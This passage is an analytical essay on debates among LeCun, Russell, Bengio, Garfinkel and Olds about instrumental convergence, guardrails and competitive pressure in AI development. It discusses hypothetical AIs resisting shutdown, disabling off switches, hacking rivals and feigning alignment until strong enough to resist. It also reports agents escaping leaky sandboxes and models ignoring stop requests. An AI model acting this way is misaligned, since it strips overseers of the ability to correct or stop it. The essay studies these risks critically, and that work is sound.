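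This is a substantial concession to people who worry about misaligned objectives. Competent developers would probably include some safeguard terms, but if they can't predict all the consequences, they may not include the right ones. LeCun thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building powerful systems with bad objectives that were "(somehow) un-modifiable". Olds's comment suggests how that could happen. A system that can better achieve its current objective if nobody changes that objective has a reason to stop people from changing it.

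### Autonomy, then and now

LeCun also thought the whole discussion premature. He wrote that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell called this a very weak argument. A better optimiser with the wrong objective would be a problem, and one can see this without knowing how a future system will achieve its objective.

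LeCun replied that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". He said that engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and that it then carried out its task without regard to that objective, so it could not spontaneously depart from what it had learned. Systems that could devise new strategies existed in games and simple simulations, he said, but they learned too inefficiently for the real world.

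That was a reasonable description of 2019, but it is no longer a reason to postpone the question. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and LeCun has warned about them. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in an April 2026 lecture that almost none of these systems could predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous".

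In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that such incidents did not worry him. He said that the agents had done exactly what people asked, but that the sandboxes that should have contained them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

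LeCun may be right about the cause, but in 2019 he relied on the competence of the people who would build these machines, and now he blames the failures on their incompetence. Olds's trading AI would also be doing what somebody had asked. The incidents show that people don't always take available precautions. They don't show that AI agents seek power, and they may lead developers to build better sandboxes, as LeCun's case for correcting mistakes would predict.

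### Goals with guardrails, or no goals

LeCun proposes "objective-driven AI". Such a system would use a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. It would search for a sequence of actions that achieves its objective without breaking its guardrails. In a July 2025 talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said the system would have to obey the guardrails "by construction".

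The following month, Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, and LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. LeCun thought the two essential guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for human control*. He also wanted many simpler ones, such as a rule against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife, an example in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

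A guardrail that works as LeCun describes would be stronger than a penalty. If the trading AI could earn $20 billion by disabling its off switch, it would disable the switch and accept the $10 billion penalty. A guardrail would rule out the plan no matter how much it earned. But it can rule out only plans that the system recognises as violating it, so the world model has to predict the consequences correctly and somebody has to define what counts as resisting shutdown.

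LeCun acknowledges part of this difficulty. In 2019 he wrote that "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent the behaviour that worried Russell. In the 2025 talk he said that designing or training suitable objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though not infeasible. He expected AI to progress gradually, through machines about as intelligent as a rat or a cat, which would leave time to make it safe. This is his best answer to Bengio's worry about time, if progress is in fact gradual.

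LeCun also compared the risk that an AI would do something dangerous to at least some people with the risk that one's next jetliner will blow up. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that governments regulate aviation far more strictly than AI. LeCun answered that AI systems for medicine and driving also need testing and official approval, and that the risk of major harm from chatbots is small. But as LeCun said, jetliners are safe because engineers spent decades improving them. AI might become that safe after similar work, but the comparison can't establish how safe the first powerful systems will be.

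By February 2026, Bengio and LeCun disagreed about whether AI should have goals. According to LeCun, Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals could give it dangerous drives. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but thought this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text.

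Bengio had described the plan in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025). He wants to train an AI that, like the laws of physics, yields predictions without favouring any outcome. Its training data would mark verified facts differently from things people have only claimed, so that users could ask what the system takes to be true instead of what a person would say.

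Olds's argument begins with giving a smart agent a goal. Bengio would avoid that step, while LeCun would take it and rely on guardrails as the "something special". LeCun is right that prediction alone would not run a trading fund. A predictor could estimate what would follow from a trade, but a person or another system would have to decide whether to make it. Bengio's organisation LawZero intends its AI to serve as a guardrail for other systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* This resembles the second machine that LeCun proposed in 2019, except that Bengio wants the checking machine to have no goal of its own.

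## Can developers simply choose goals that avoid the problem?

LeCun's guardrails and Bengio's goal-free predictor are both attempts to design AI so that the problem doesn't arise. In 2020, a user named Elliot Olds argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that such designs have drawbacks. Only the name and the subject link this user to the Facebook commenter, and the user's forum profile doesn't mention the debate with LeCun.

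Olds was putting questions to Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Garfinkel had criticised the classic arguments for AI risk in a long podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, and then invited questions about it on the forum. He had once found the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* convincing but no longer did. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he told another user that he still put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a century at 0.1% to 1%, which he thought more than enough to justify a lot of work. He also said in the interview that anyone who tries to persuade the public that these arguments are false has some obligation to represent them accurately. Olds had made much the same complaint to LeCun.

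### A small target

As Olds summarised the interview, Garfinkel argued that even if almost all goals lead to instrumental convergence, people can choose from the very small set that doesn't. This is a good objection to inferring that an AI will probably show instrumental convergence because most goals lead to it. Turner's theorem, for instance, is based on counting goals and doesn't account for which ones anybody would choose.

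To give a system a safe goal, developers would have to recognise one, get the system to adopt it, and check that it had. If they could do all this reliably, it wouldn't matter how few goals are safe. Only about one in a thousand of the nearly 12 million five-letter strings is an English word, yet people type words routinely because they know which strings are words and can see what they have typed. LeCun thought the equivalent task for goals was fairly easy. But if developers often fail at it, the rarity of safe goals matters a lot, because a goal that a system acquires by accident is more likely to be one of the many that reward survival and power.

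For quick errands, such as Gallow's milk delivery, developers can easily find goals that give an AI little reason to seek power. But people also want AI that can run an investment fund or a company for years, and goals that power would not help with are much harder to find for those jobs.

### The price of restraint

Olds replied that avoiding instrumental convergence makes an AI less capable, because developers basically have to rule out a "broad class of things" that would be useful to it. A system prepared to gather power, and even to kill, to achieve its goals is "by definition more powerful" than one that refuses to do either. Since many groups are trying to build AGI, Olds asked whether the first AGI to exhibit instrumental convergence would therefore have a huge advantage over the others.

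Part of this is a mathematical fact. Let *R* be the set of plans open to a restricted AI, *A* the larger set open to an unrestricted one, and *V* the value of a plan to whoever is counting. Since *A* contains everything in *R*,

max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *R*.

The unrestricted AI can do whatever the restricted one would have done, so its best achievable result is at least as good. This doesn't imply that its advantage is huge, and the advantage is zero if the best plan was already permitted.

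Suppose a restricted trading AI makes $1 billion a year by trading honestly. An unrestricted AI could also break into its rivals' computers, which would raise its profit to $1.2 billion if nobody stopped it.

| How others respond | Best plan for the unrestricted AI | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | Break in | $1.2 billion |
| Regulators have a 30% chance of catching a break-in and taking all the profit | Trade honestly | $1 billion |
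| The same, and clients with half the money refuse to deal with an unrestricted AI | Trade honestly | $0.5 billion |

With a 30% chance of losing everything, breaking in is worth only $0.84 billion, so the unrestricted AI does best by behaving like the restricted one. If clients also withhold half the money, every plan earns half as much and the unrestricted AI does worse than the restricted one. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which assumes that other people treat the two systems alike. Here clients withhold money because of what the AI could do, even if it never does it. People accept contractual restrictions for similar reasons, since few would lend to a borrower who was free not to repay.

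The advantage Olds describes can therefore disappear, but only if others can catch and punish forbidden actions and tell which systems have restrictions. In this example, punishment deters a break-in if the chance of catching it is above one in six. If the forbidden plan were worth $10 billion, the chance would have to be above 90%. An AI far more capable than its regulators might be harder to catch and punish, so deterrence would be weakest in the case that worried Olds most.

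A firm gains if its AI acquires customers, capital and influence on its behalf, but it gains little if the AI refuses to let the firm switch it off, which most buyers would see as a defect. Commercial competition, which Mallah had raised in the Facebook thread, therefore puts more pressure on developers to permit the pursuit of power than to permit resistance to shutdown. But the two can be hard to separate. A firm or an army would want its AI to resist outsiders' attempts to disable it, and would then rely on the AI to tell outsiders from operators and to obey the operators even when this prevents it from achieving its goal.

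In his replies to Olds's questions, Garfinkel addressed most of the other points but not this one. He came closest when answering a question about history. In the interview, he had compared the AI revolution to the agricultural one, which no single group at the time could have steered. Olds suggested that the comparison gets worse the faster AI develops, because whoever shaped a first AGI stronger than the rest of the world would have enormous influence on the future. Garfinkel agreed and explained why early farmers had been in a different position.

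The world then had many political communities with different interests and a limited ability to coerce one another or make credible commitments. If a practice gave groups an edge, some group was almost bound to adopt it, and the others had to copy it or lose influence. Garfinkel thought this was why farming spread almost inevitably, even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred to live as hunter-gatherers.

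Garfinkel's reasoning also applies to the goals of AI systems, though he wasn't discussing them here. If seeking power gives an AI's owners a similar edge, some developers may not choose a safer goal, even though each is free to. His account also suggests that this could be prevented by coercion, which would allow punishment, and by credible commitments, which would let each group show the others that its AI has restrictions.

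### Would the faults show in time?

Developers might try to choose a safe goal and get it slightly wrong. Olds asked whether an AI could seem aligned throughout training and turn out to be misaligned only once it was extremely powerful. The most powerful agent on earth would have resources and strategies that no training environment could offer, and AI systems can behave very differently in different environments.

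Garfinkel answered that a system's goals and capabilities tend to develop together. He gave the example of a house-cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimise dust. Somebody might not see in advance why this is a bad idea, but they would find out while training it, well before the simulated robot learned how to take over the world and probably before it learned to operate door knobs. Garfinkel thought that in many contexts almost any hand-written reward function would fail this visibly. Sane people would therefore not deploy such robots until they had better techniques for learning what behaviour users or developers prefer.

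On this view, an accidental catastrophe happens only if a promising-looking training method produces murderous systems and people don't notice serious problems with the method until they have built one. Garfinkel was sceptical of both conditions. He thought a method based on learning human preferences would have to be "really terrible" to lead to anything like mass murder, though he allowed that arguments about mesa-optimisation might count against this intuition. In mesa-optimisation, training produces a system that pursues its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

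The two failures may not be independent. If they were, and each had a 10% chance, the chance of both would be 1%. But a method that rewards a system for behaviour that people approve of could teach it to behave well only when people are watching. The same flaw would then both make the system dangerous and hide the danger.

The dust robot is also an easy case because it has no reason to hide what it is doing. Olds's stock-market AI might have a reason. Suppose it has a 5% chance of successfully resisting shutdown today and would have a 60% chance after another year of growth. If its developers would change its goal after a failed attempt, it does better to cooperate for now. Instrumental convergence can therefore give an AI a reason to look safe, and a developer could easily mistake that appearance for success.

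Garfinkel replied that if a technique tended to make systems deceptive, he would expect people to see some failed or harmless attempts at deception first. This requires a stage at which systems are capable enough to try deceiving people but not to get away with it. Garfinkel expected that stage to be long. He imagined countless training runs over several years, producing many systems of intermediate ability in many domains, rather than a single run in which a system looks harmless at the start and takes over the world at the end. He said the risk would presumably be higher if progress were more sudden.

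The shutdown tests of 2025 and 2026 fit his expectation fairly well. Models kept working on low-stakes maths and programming tasks after being asked to stop, and researchers noticed and looked for the cause. But such tests are weak evidence about a model that behaves well because it is being tested, which is the case Olds asked about.

Developers might also notice a fault without fixing it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is optimistic for reasons similar to Garfinkel's. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, he expects people to see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He thinks a likely crux is whether machine learning researchers will really solve these problems or will apply patches that stop working as systems improve. The clearer instructions that got models to accept shutdown could be a real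 solution or a patch. They worked very well in some tests, but nobody has shown that they would work on a system with much more to gain from ignoring them.

Olds had suggested that the disagreement was over how hard alignment is. Garfinkel thought it was over whether people would unwittingly build destructive systems before they had worked alignment out. He pointed out that the risk of an accident could be low even if alignment proved very hard, because developers who couldn't build safe AI house cleaners or city planners by a given year might do without them. This depends on developers being willing to wait. If an unrestricted system gives its owner a large advantage, as Olds argued, waiting means giving up that advantage, and the groups most willing to take the risk won't wait.

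### One AGI or several

Garfinkel's hope that people will learn from small failures depends heavily on gradual progress. In the interview, 80,000 Hours asked him about what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, which he thought many classic arguments assumed. In this scenario, AI systems remain narrow for some time and don't change the world much. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system about as capable as a person at most things. Garfinkel thought it at least as plausible that systems would gradually become more general, so that by the time one could do everything a person can, many others would already be superhuman in some respects. He also took seriously the idea, which he credited to his colleague Eric Drexler, that specialised systems might continue to do most of the work.

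Olds doubted that this would help much. Even if progress were fairly smooth, one group might build AGI a few months before the next. If that AGI replaced the slower, less intelligent humans managing the group's narrow systems, the systems would work together more effectively, and a few months might be enough for the group to pull far ahead. Garfinkel expected people to automate this kind of management gradually too. He accepted that general systems might be especially useful for it, but he could also imagine a system that was good at allocating computing power between training runs and could do little else. He argued that smoother progress makes it harder to explain how one group gets far ahead, though he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen.

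Olds's position on specialisation has held up better than his opponents'. The language models in the shutdown tests could solve maths problems, write programs and operate a computer, without a separate system for each task. This doesn't settle whether one developer could gain a decisive lead, because several companies now have such models.

Olds also asked whether several unaligned AGIs competing for power would be an existential risk even if none had a decisive lead. One might prove better at growing or at sabotaging the others, or they might reach a stalemate and cooperate on a compromise that left people out. Garfinkel shared this concern. He wouldn't count on badly misaligned systems to balance each other out, just as endangered gorillas shouldn't count on warring human communities to do so. He saw the benefit of gradual progress as giving people more warnings and more chances to learn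 by trial and error. He did not think spreading power among many systems was much protection in itself, since most of those systems would still have to be safe.

### People who want the power

Garfinkel and Shah both assume that developers would avoid dangerous goals if they recognised them. Omohundro made a similar assumption in a passage that Olds quotes and disputes in *All of Elliot_Olds's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that nobody powerful wants to create unsafe AI, although powerful people do want to take advantage of what AI can do. He also wrote that none of the valuable capabilities one can specify concretely requires unsafe behaviour.

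If the claim about capabilities were true, a developer could forbid all unsafe behaviour and still get everything worth having, so Olds's trade-off would hardly matter. Olds answered that many powerful people might want a capability that would make them "emperors of the universe for all time" even if it was unsafe, especially if holding back gave their rivals a better chance of getting it.

The emperor example is extravagant, but its reasoning about rivals also applies to ordinary governments. Suppose a government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a powerful AI if it builds one, and a 50% chance of being conquered if only its rival does. If it considers both outcomes equally bad and expects the rival to go ahead, building looks safer as long as it lowers the chance of conquest to below about 40%. The rival can reason in the same way. Both may then build a powerful AI, even if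 they judge the danger correctly and would each have preferred that nobody had one.

A would-be emperor who tells an AI to seek power poses a different problem from the one in Olds's Facebook comment, where an AI seeks power although nobody asked it to. Such a ruler would still want the AI to obey and to shut down on command, and so would have a selfish reason to care about part of value alignment. But an AI that is safe for its owner can be very dangerous for everybody else. Garfinkel's point that people are free to choose an AI's goals offers no protection against an owner who chooses power as the goal.
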